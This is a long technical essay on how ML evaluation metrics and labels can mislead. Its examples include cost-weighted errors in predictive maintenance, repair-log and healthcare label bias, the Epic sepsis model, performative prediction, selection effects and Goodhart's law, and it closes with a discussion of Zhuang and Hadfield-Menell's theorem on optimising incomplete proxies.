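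With five classes, the model has to estimate the probability of each one, and the engineer then chooses the answer with the lowest expected cost instead of applying a single cutoff. If a truck has a 97% chance of being healthy and a 3% chance of imminent failure, calling it healthy costs $0.03 \times 500 = 15$ points on average, and calling it an imminent failure costs $0.97 \times 10 = 9.7$. The three classes in between cost from 14.7 to 18.8. The best answer is therefore "failure imminent", even though it has a 97% chance of being wrong.

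Fixing the price of each error in advance stops competitors from choosing whichever metric suits their model. The prices are still a simplification, because they leave out the cost of a correct warning, differences in cost between trucks, and limits on the workshop's time.

### A benchmark of machine tools

*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Taduri, Dhande and colleagues, 2025) also compares models by cost. It assumes that a missed failure costs \$25,000, a correct alarm \$5,000 and a false alarm \$500. It mainly compares ordinary classifiers with a "causal" model, which computes extra inputs from a diagram of how machines fail. The December 2025 version reports results for 2,000 test machines with 66 failures, which would cost \$1,650,000 without any model.

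| Model | Failures caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, default cutoff | 54 | 346 | \$743,000 |
| Logistic regression, cutoff tuned for cost | 55 | 488 | \$794,000 |
| Decision tree, cutoff tuned for cost | 58 | 165 | \$572,500 |
| Causal model | 58 | 5 | \$492,500 |
| Engineering rules with tuned limits | 66 | 294 | \$477,000 |

The first version reported that the causal model cut costs by 70.2% and beat the best conventional model by \$80,000. In the February 2026 revision, a random forest that the first version had not included cut costs by 70.8%, more than the causal model's 66.4%.

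All four authors work for Causify AI, and the paper's first version lists "validation of causal AI value proposition" among its contributions. The revised result goes against the company's interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.

The data limit what either version can show. The first version describes them as operational data from 10,000 machines, but they are the same synthetic AI4I records that Dale Luche and colleagues used, and the revision calls them synthetic. The dataset's creator generated failures by rules, such as one that makes a machine fail from overstrain when tool wear multiplied by torque passes a limit. The causal model receives that product as an input, along with mechanical power and the temperature difference, which determine two other kinds of failure. It therefore starts with the formulas behind most of the labels, which a real plant would not have.

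Even in the first version, the engineering rules cost \$15,500 less than the causal model. Taduri and colleagues set the rules aside, arguing that 294 false alarms would overwhelm the crew. If they are right, a false alarm costs more than the assumed \$500. The causal model becomes cheaper than the rules once that price exceeds about \$554, an increase of only 11%.

The logistic regression results are poor evidence for or against tuning the cutoff for cost, because inconsistencies in the reported figures suggest mistakes in the calculations. The tuned cutoff did \$51,000 worse than the default, which Taduri and colleagues attribute to overfitting, meaning that the cutoff suited the training machines too closely. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned cutoff also saved less on the training data, 55.8% compared with 56.9%. They searched cutoffs from 0.01 to 0.99 for the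 one with the lowest training cost, so it should have saved at least as much there as the default of 0.5. They also report the same numbers of hits, misses and false alarms for a Bayesian version of the model as for the default one, but a cost of \$878,000 instead of \$743,000.

### Training on the true costs

Even when the harm of each kind of error is known, building it into training so that the model learns to avoid the most harmful errors can make the results worse. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

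They used 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single diagnosis or no finding, and trained a standard image network to give a probability for every diagnosis. In the main experiment, errors on pneumonia images counted 99 times as much as errors on any other image. The weighted loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$\ell^w(p, y) = -w_y \ln p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the right class and $w_y$ is the weight of that class. One set of networks trained on this loss. A second set trained on the ordinary loss, with all weights equal, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities $q$ afterwards:

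$$p^w_y = \frac{w_y\, q_y}{\sum_k w_k\, q_k}.$$

With two classes, this multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 99. If a plant multiplied the odds of failure by 50 and raised an alarm whenever the resulting probability exceeded one half, it would raise the same alarms as if it applied the 1/51 cutoff to the original probability.

The researchers then scored both sets on the weighted loss, which only the first set was trained to minimise. They repeated the experiment with other diagnoses, and with a different kind of network on two datasets of small photographs. The table gives averages over five training runs.

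| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weighted in training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Payoff, weighted in training | Payoff, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat photographs | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
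| Maple tree photographs | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave the lower loss in every row. The payoff columns count only whether the final diagnosis was right, again with 99 times the weight on the chosen class, and higher is better. Adjusting had a smaller advantage on this measure, and none for two of the diagnoses. For pneumonia, networks trained on the ordinary loss without any adjustment did worst on both measures, so the result does not justify treating all errors as equally serious.

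Autor and colleagues explain the result in terms of incentives. A network has to learn what distinguishes the images and choose what probability to report. Heavy weights lead it to report the right thing given what it has learned, but they can reduce what it gains by learning more. Suppose there are two classes, and the network has identified a group of X-rays with a 50% chance of showing pneumonia. With more training, it could split them into one group at 30% and another at 70%. Under the ordinary loss, this split lowers the average loss by 12%. Under the 99-to-1 loss, the best probability to report is 99.0% before the split and either 97.7% or 99.6% after it. The reports hardly change, and the loss falls by only 6%.

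The same calculation gives the opposite result when pneumonia is rare, and only about 0.3% of the training images show it. If the network learns to split a group of images with a 0.3% pneumonia rate into halves with rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, the ordinary loss falls by 3.6% and the weighted loss by 8.2%, so weighting strengthens the incentive to learn the distinction. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen at extreme probabilities. Their experiments have many classes, so the two-class calculation doesn't refute the theory, but it casts some doubt on whether weaker incentives explain the pneumonia result.

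Noise is another possible explanation. The training set has only around 200 pneumonia images, and training updates the network after every batch of 16 images. Most batches contain no pneumonia. When a pneumonia image does appear, it carries 87% of the weight in its batch, so a few unusual X-rays can have a large effect on the network. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical argument, that unweighted estimates are more precise, and reject it because the unadjusted predictions did worse than the weighted ones. This reply is weak because unadjusted predictions estimate a different quantity, so they would score badly on the weighted loss however precise they were.

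The experiment has other limits:

- The researchers picked each network's best point in training by its score on the test data, which flatters both methods. For pneumonia this doesn't affect the conclusion, since adjusting afterwards was better at every stage of training.
- They kept the usual training settings for both methods. Weighted training might have done better with settings of its own.
- The paper has not been through peer review.
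- It doesn't cover distribution shift.

An earlier study by three of the four authors treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found only a small effect. Most pump alarms are also yes-or-no questions, so moving the costs out of training probably won't improve a plant's predictions much. It is still practical, because prices change more often than models do. If the cost of a breakdown doubles, an engineer with calibrated probabilities can lower the cutoff from 1/51 to 1/101 right away, while one who trained with the old cost has to retrain the model or work out how to undo the weights.

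## Labels and records shaped by human decisions

A metric that assigns the right costs to errors still needs labels that show when machines failed, and few plants have them. Plants usually record when somebody replaced a part. The timing of a replacement depends on the machine, but also on the technician, the service contract and the spares in stock.

### Repair logs as labels

A model trained on a repair log learns the probability that a technician will replace a part with readings $x$:

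$$P(\text{replaced} \mid x) = P(\text{replaced} \mid \text{faulty}, x)\,P(\text{faulty} \mid x) + P(\text{replaced} \mid \text{healthy}, x)\,P(\text{healthy} \mid x).$$

How often a part is replaced depends on technicians' decisions as well as the machine's condition. Suppose the same part has a 10% chance of being faulty at each of two hospitals. At the first, technicians replace 90% of faulty parts and, to be safe, 20% of healthy ones, so they replace 27% of all parts. At the second, they replace 50% of faulty parts and 2% of healthy ones, or 6.8% overall. A model that can tell the hospitals apart will rate the first one's parts as about four times as risky, and its ratings will look accurate when tested on the same logs.

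*Filtering Misleading Repair Log Labels to Improve Predictive Maintenance Models*, a 2022 conference paper by del Moral, Nowaczyk and Pashami, lists several reasons why a manufacturer's service log for hospital steam sterilizers, which clean surgical equipment, is a poor record of faults. A technician may replace a part as a precaution or after a wrong diagnosis. When a technician replaces several parts at once, nobody knows which one was faulty. Hospital staff and rival service companies also do repairs that never reach the log. Even when a replaced part had failed, the log doesn't show when the fault began, so an engineer who labels the weeks before the repair as "faulty" may mislabel a long stretch of data.

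The researchers had two years of data from 67 sterilizers, with 275 maintenance events in which a technician replaced components. They described each sterilizing cycle by 86 features and used the change in each feature's running average. They labeled the last 75 cycles before a replacement, about 15 days, as "alarm" and the 75 cycles before those as "safe".

Their method assumes that replacements with the same cause have similar symptoms. It searches for a large group of replacements that predict each other. For each replacement in a candidate group, the method trains a classifier on the others and tests it on the one left out. The group gains a point if the AUROC is above 0.9 and loses a third of a point otherwise. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best groups found so far, searches for the group with the highest total.

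In the first half-year this kept 17 of 34 replacements, and the classifiers could predict only seven of those at the required level. With so few examples, the search can pick up trends in the weather or the water temperature. The researchers therefore ran the resulting model on the next half-year, collected its false alarms, and repeated the search with these added as "safe" examples. The search could also leave out false alarms, because some were probably real faults that nobody had logged.

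| Test period | Training labels | Replacements predicted | Replacements missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second year | Filtered replacements | 24 | 70 | 76 |
| Second year | Filtered replacements and false alarms | 30 | 64 | 67 |
| Last half-year | Filtered replacements | 7 | 40 | 53 |
| Last half-year | Filtered replacements and false alarms | 12 | 35 | 47 |

Adding the false alarms to the training data improved every count, but even the better model missed about two-thirds of the replacements in the second year. The improvement may come partly from newer data, because the false alarms date from half a year after the other training examples. The paper gives 76 and 53 as the numbers of false alarms used in training, and the same two numbers appear in the test results, although training and testing cover different periods. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if false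 alarms from the test period entered the training data, the reported gains are overstated.

The paper also claims that filtering the log works better than using it raw, but the experiment did not include a model trained on the raw log. A filter of this kind might also keep the wrong replacements. If technicians change a valve every summer, those replacements will predict each other very well. Because the researchers scored the models against later replacements, a model that had learned the technicians' habits would score well.

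### Spending as a label for need

A label that records human decisions can also be biased against a group of people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a well-known example, an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost seems a reasonable proxy for need because sick people's care costs more on average.

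Cost also depends on whether a patient gets care. At the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about \$1,800 a year less than care for white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to treatment. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients in the referred group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

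An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs, so the algorithm predicted its label well for both groups. It also didn't use patients' race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer also tried a label that combined health and cost. Black patients had had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the combined label reduced this gap by 84%.

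A pump company could make the same mistake by using repair spending as a label for wear. A site with a small budget would have few repairs, so the model would predict that its pumps were in good condition.

### When good care hides danger

Past decisions can also change what the inputs seem to mean, even when the label, such as whether a patient died, is exactly right. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted deaths from pneumonia so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a model that produced readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

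The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. The rule would also have held in a test set from the same hospitals. But a hospital that followed the rule and sent these patients home would have withheld the treatment that made them look safe. The team chose logistic regression over the neural network because nobody could check what else the network had learned.

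Caruana and colleagues later trained a model whose prediction is a sum of separate effects, so doctors can inspect each one. In this model, asthma also lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor could see that effect and delete it. Deleting it prevents one dangerous mistake but doesn't reveal the risk of an untreated patient with asthma, because the data include almost no such patients.

Well-maintained machines create the same pattern. If the crew always services hot-running pumps early, those pumps may fail less often than the rest, and a model trained on the records will predict a lower risk of failure for pumps that run hot.

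In the notation used earlier, $Y(d)$ is the outcome after decision $d$. Let $Y = 1$ mean a failure and let $\pi_0$ be the policy the crew followed while the plant collected its data. An ordinary model estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(\pi_0(X)) \mid X = x\,],$$

the risk of failure if the crew carries on as before. To decide whether to service a pump, the planner needs the effect of servicing it:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(\text{leave}) - Y(\text{service}) \mid X = x\,].$$

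Ranking pumps by their risk of failure can give the opposite order to ranking them by how much a service would reduce that risk. Suppose pump A has a cracked shaft that servicing can't fix, so a service would cut its risk only from 60% to 55%. Pump B needs a new seal, and a service would cut its risk from 20% to 2%. A ranking by risk puts A first, but servicing B would reduce risk by more than three times as much.

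### Estimating what maintenance does

Comparing serviced and unserviced machines doesn't measure the effect of servicing, because crews focus on the machines they worry about. In a made-up fleet, for example, monthly servicing halves the failure rate of both old and new pumps.

| | Monthly servicing | No monthly servicing |
|---|---|---|
| Old pumps | 180 of 900 failed (20%) | 40 of 100 failed (40%) |
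| New pumps | 2 of 100 failed (2%) | 36 of 900 failed (4%) |
| All pumps | 182 of 1,000 failed (18.2%) | 76 of 1,000 failed (7.6%) |

In the bottom row, the serviced pumps fail more than twice as often as the unserviced ones, because most of them are old. Age is a confounder, a variable that affects both the decision and the outcome. If the log includes age, an engineer can compare pumps of the same age and average the results. Servicing every pump would give a failure rate of 11%, and servicing none would give 22%.

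Vanderschueren, Boute and colleagues, in *Optimizing the preventive maintenance frequency with causal machine learning*, make this kind of correction with many variables at once. This is the journal version of the study of more than 4,000 maintenance contracts mentioned earlier, led from KU Leuven in Belgium. For each machine $i$, they look for the frequency of preventive maintenance $t$ that minimises

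$$c_i(t) = c_t\,t + c_o\,o_i(t) + c_f\,f_i(t),$$

where $o_i(t)$ and $f_i(t)$ are the overhauls and failures that would follow at that frequency. After rescaling for confidentiality, a preventive visit costs €73, an overhaul €207 and a failure €104.

The contracts show what happened at only one frequency per machine. To fill in the rest, the researchers train a pair of neural networks. One invents outcomes for the frequencies a machine didn't receive, and the other tries to tell these from the real outcome. A third network then learns from the real and invented outcomes together. The approach needs three assumptions:

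- **Consistency.** The recorded frequency is the one the machine actually received. This fails if clients skip visits.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of machine had some chance of receiving every frequency. This fails if machines over five years old always get at least ten visits.
- **No hidden confounders.** The data include everything that influenced both the choice of frequency and the outcome. This fails if crews visited some locations more often and nobody recorded the location.

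An engineer can check overlap in the data, but no test of the data can rule out a hidden confounder, so someone who knows how the planners made their decisions has to judge whether the records are complete.

Measuring the cost of a wrong maintenance frequency requires knowing the outcome at every frequency, so the researchers simulated the failures and overhauls. The machines' characteristics and the maintenance frequencies in the training data were real. The researchers' causal method chose frequencies that cost 7% more than the best possible ones. The excess was 11% for an ordinary neural network that made no correction for past decisions, and 24% for a single frequency applied to all machines. When the researchers assigned frequencies at random in the simulated history, the ordinary network predicted about as well as the causal method.

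Most of the saving therefore came from treating machines individually, and the causal correction added about four percentage points. A real plant might gain less, because the simulated failures depended only on recorded characteristics, maintenance frequency and random noise, so the assumption of no hidden confounders was guaranteed to hold.

### Predictions made after doctors have acted

The Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital warning system mentioned earlier, calculates a new risk score every few minutes from a patient's electronic record. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the outside evaluation that found so many missed cases, covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. According to Fierce Healthcare, the developer's documentation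 and related studies gave 0.76 to 0.83, and only 12% of alerts were correct at the hospital's chosen cutoff. The model also performed poorly at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pools three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and finds an average AUROC of 0.65.

Part of the gap between offline metrics and performance in deployment comes from how the label is defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes. Hospital staff assign these codes to get paid, and a code gives little information about when the illness began.

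The model's inputs have a related problem because they include antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

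| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The score of 0.87 includes predictions made when the patient already had sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first order lowers the AUROC to slightly below chance, so the model gave doctors at this hospital almost no new warning.

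Some of this drop has other causes. Any model will do worse early in a stay, when there is less information. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model, so more than half of the drop may be due to the earlier timing. The evaluation also used each patient's highest score, which could favor patients without sepsis because they had more scores. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, which allows for about 15 scores, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and could have had more than 250. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes.

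Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital tunes on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. The improvement is large, but at a threshold that catches 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

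These labels also depend on doctors. A patient counts as having sepsis only if somebody ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so an untreated case counts as healthy. An alert may prompt those orders and so make the prediction look right. This could favour the new version in the comparison, because it was sending alerts while the old one ran silently. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

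The timing of the label matters too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. The 2026 evaluation used the same definition, and in two of its four health systems the new version's median warning came 1.9 and 4.2 hours before patients met it. Eight cases are too few for a precise comparison, but a warning that comes before the label can still come after a doctor would have started treatment.

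### Alarms that prevent their own confirmation

Once a crew acts on a model's alarms, the records change again. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 machine-weeks with 330 failures, the model raises an alarm whenever vibration is high. In the stored records, nobody serviced the pumps in response to vibration. After deployment, the crew services every flagged pump, which prevents 95% of the failures that would have followed.

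| | Stored records | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 high-vibration weeks | 200 | 10 |
| Failures in 9,000 low-vibration weeks | 130 | 130 |
| Alarms followed by a failure | 20% | 1% |
| Recall | 61% | 7% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.49 |

The model has prevented 190 failures. Using the earlier costs of 50 units for a missed failure and 1 for a false alarm, it has cut the total from 16,500 to 7,800. But the log after deployment contains 990 alarms with no failure, and it doesn't show which 190 prevented a failure and which 800 were false. A manager who monitored the AUROC would probably switch the model off.

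van Amsterdam and colleagues, whose cancer clinic showed how a harmful model can keep a high AUROC, also describe this opposite case. Whether a change in AUROC is good news depends on what the crew did before and how it uses the forecasts. Their results, applied to pumps, are as follows.

| Servicing before the model | Servicing with the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
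| No pumps | High-risk pumps only | More failures | Fewer failures |
| All pumps | High-risk pumps only | Fewer failures | More failures |
| No pumps | Low-risk pumps only | Fewer failures | More failures |
| All pumps | Low-risk pumps only | More failures | Fewer failures |

The first row describes the plant above, and the last one describes the clinic. None of the conditions for harm involve the model's accuracy on historical data. In simulations with treatments that helped on average, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. The proofs cover only models with one yes-or-no input and past policies that treated everyone or no one. Few plants are that simple, so the table is more useful as a warning against relying on the AUROC alone than as a test.

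### Retraining on the model's own effects

The usual response to a falling score is to retrain on recent data. In the plant above, the failure rate in recent data is 1.0% at high vibration and 1.4% at low vibration, so the retrained model treats high vibration as a sign of safety. Both rates are below the cutoff of 1/51, or about 2%, so the model stops raising alarms and the 190 prevented failures return. Once the model is retrained on data that include those failures, it predicts high risk at high vibration again, and the cycle repeats. Pooling old and new records only delays this. If the crew keeps servicing every flagged pump and each period adds another 10,000 machine-weeks, the estimated risk at high vibration falls below the cutoff after 19 periods.

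Predictions that influence the outcomes they forecast are called performative. The theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data after somebody deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives a compact statement of the retraining rule, in which each new model minimises the loss on data that the previous one helped to produce:

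$$\theta_{i+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_i)}\,[\,\ell(Z;\theta)\,].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces.

The plant with the 2% cutoff has no stable model, because the crew's response switches from everything to nothing. Suppose instead that the crew responds gradually. If the model predicts a risk $q$ for high-vibration pumps, the crew services a share $4q$ of them, up to 100%. The failure rate is then

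$$0.2\,(1 - 0.95 \times 4q) = 0.2 - 0.76\,q.$$

If the first prediction is 20%, retraining gives 4.8%, 16.4%, 7.6%, 14.2% and so on, with smaller and smaller swings around 11.4%, where the prediction matches the outcome exactly. If the crew responds more strongly, with a share of $6q$, the predictions end up alternating between 1% and 19%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under certain conditions, including that the loss has a clear single minimum and the data don't react too strongly to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that without such conditions, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. A 2023 review that shares the original paper's main title, *Performative Prediction*, describes extensions of the theory, including one in which users lose trust in a model after bad predictions and respond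 to it less.

A similar problem can arise when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated training of this kind caused the output to degenerate. It also reports a proof that retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

Neither stability nor performative optimality makes a model useful. At the stable prediction of 11.4%, the crew services fewer than half of the high-vibration pumps, and 114 of every 1,000 fail. Servicing all of them would reduce that to 10. With squared-error loss, the performatively optimal model predicts a risk of 23%, so the crew services 92% of the pumps and only 25 of every 1,000 fail. This forecast is about nine times too high, but its average error is lower than the stable one's (0.067 against 0.101) because the outcomes have become easier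 to predict. Fewer pumps fail only because the crew responds to high predicted risk by servicing pumps rather than giving up on them.

The plant can avoid much of this by recording more than alarms and failures. If the crew notes the condition of every part it removes, the engineer will find about 200 parts close to failure among the 1,000 alarms and can see that the model still works. The log should also include the service itself, so that a retrained model doesn't count a pump as safe when servicing prevented its failure. The plant will still lack examples of high-vibration pumps that nobody serviced, unless it keeps the old records or leaves a few randomly chosen flagged pumps alone. A note that a bearing was "close to failure" is again a technician's judgement, so it helps to measure the wear as well.

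## What happens when a proxy is selected on or optimised

Measuring the wear on every removed bearing would bring the plant's labels closer to the goal, but some gap between proxy and goal nearly always remains. The gap matters more when someone uses the proxy to choose among candidates, because the highest-scoring candidate tends to have a large error in its favour.

### The best of a hundred models

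Suppose an engineer has 100 candidate models. Let $G$ be a model's true value relative to the average candidate, and let its score be $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is independent noise. Both $G$ and $\xi$ are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so $M$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$.

The highest of $n$ independent standard normal values is below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the highest value, so its average is

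$$\int x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx \approx 2.51 \quad \text{for } n = 100,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The best of the 100 scores is therefore about $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.5$ on average.

$G$ and $\xi$ have the same distribution and add up to the score, so given a score of $m$, each has an expected value of $m/2$. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.8, half of its score.

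| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Searching longer still helps, but the gap between the score and the true value grows.

Suppose the engineer is choosing among candidate maintenance models whose true accuracies average 88%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and compares them on 1,000 independent validation windows. The standard error of each measured accuracy is also about one point. The winner should score about 91.5% on the validation set but have a true accuracy of about 89.8%. In practice, all the candidates are scored on the same windows, so they share part of their error. An easy set of windows raises every score, and only the error that differs between models can affect which one the engineer picks.

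A fresh test set would correct the estimate to about 89.8%, because the winner's luck on the validation windows doesn't carry over. But if the noise comes from the labels, as with the night-shift clerk's tags, a fresh test set labelled the same way won't correct the estimate.

With unequal variances, the expected true value is the score multiplied by $\text{Var}(G)/(\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\xi))$, so the model with the higher score can be the worse choice. If $\text{Var}(G) = 1$, a model that scores 3 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected value of 0.75, while one that scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6. A high score from a handful of machines therefore warrants caution.

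These results all depend on the noise being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, $M = G + \xi$, with other kinds of noise. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the highest proxy values.

In a simpler case, where errors are rare but large, testing more candidates can lead to a worse choice. Suppose every score is exact, except that each model has a 1% chance of a data leak that adds 10 to its score. With 10 candidates there is usually no leak, and the winner's expected true value is 1.4. With 100 candidates there is a 63% chance of at least one leak, and a leaky model will almost certainly win whatever its quality. The winner's expected true value falls to 1.1, compared with 2.5 if there were no leaks. With 1,000 candidates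 it recovers to about 1.5, but only because the engineer is then choosing the best of about ten leaky models.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A common paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

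The selection effect above is regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest form to beat, because the chooser can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a high score.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose a plant's records cover pumps greased every four to twelve weeks, and those greased more often failed less often. A planner who extrapolates from this and has every pump greased daily may cause failures, because too much grease makes a bearing overheat. The records include no pumps greased daily, so discounting the forecast for noise would not reveal the problem.

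Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy and a goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, sites with more staff might log more inspections and also have fewer breakdowns. If management requires every site to log more inspections without hiring anyone, the number of logged inspections will rise, but the pumps will break down as often as before. Management could discover this by running an experiment at a few sites first.

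Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with a reason to game the proxy. A contractor whose bonus depends on the number of days without a breakdown can record breakdowns as planned replacements. More data from the contractor won't help, so the plant has to check the entries against something the contractor doesn't control, such as motor current.

### Leaving something valuable out of the proxy

Proxies often fail because they leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study when this makes optimisation harmful. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and a person's utility $U(s)$ depends on all of them. A machine changes the state to increase a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. The model makes these assumptions:

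- Utility is continuous and increases with every attribute, and the proxy does the same for the attributes it includes.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy stays fixed, and the machine eventually brings it as close as possible to its highest feasible value.

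Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were higher, the machine could increase the proxy by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

A later paper gives a small example of how this can first help and then hurt. Utility is $x + y$, where $x$ and $y$ are non-negative attributes subject to the resource limit $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. In a pump plant, $x$ could be this year's output and $y$ the condition of the machines. Starting from (3, 3), the plant first uses its spare resources to increase output, then begins to cut maintenance.

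| Output $x$ (the proxy) | Condition $y$ | Utility $x + y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The best feasible state has $x$ and $y$ both at 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. The proxy rises in every row, so a manager who sees only output would notice nothing wrong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem states when optimising a proxy can push utility below any given level. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the state either infeasible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns and rising costs. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation service values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the sum of the four attributes'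 squares cannot exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the designer puts in the proxy, optimisation eventually leaves total utility lower than at the start. The loss in this example is limited, however, because the omitted attributes stop at zero. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, total utility ends at 14.1 out of a possible 20.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the source of the two-attribute example, Neth (2026) objects that the theorem's condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss in any particular case. For example, if the plant starts from (2, 2), its utility rises from 4 to 4.25 because the condition attribute can't fall below zero. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimising a proxy can plainly do harm under those functions too.

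Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so fully optimising the proxy can never reach the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state, so fully optimising the proxy must end in a loss. The plant meets Actual Balance if it starts from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

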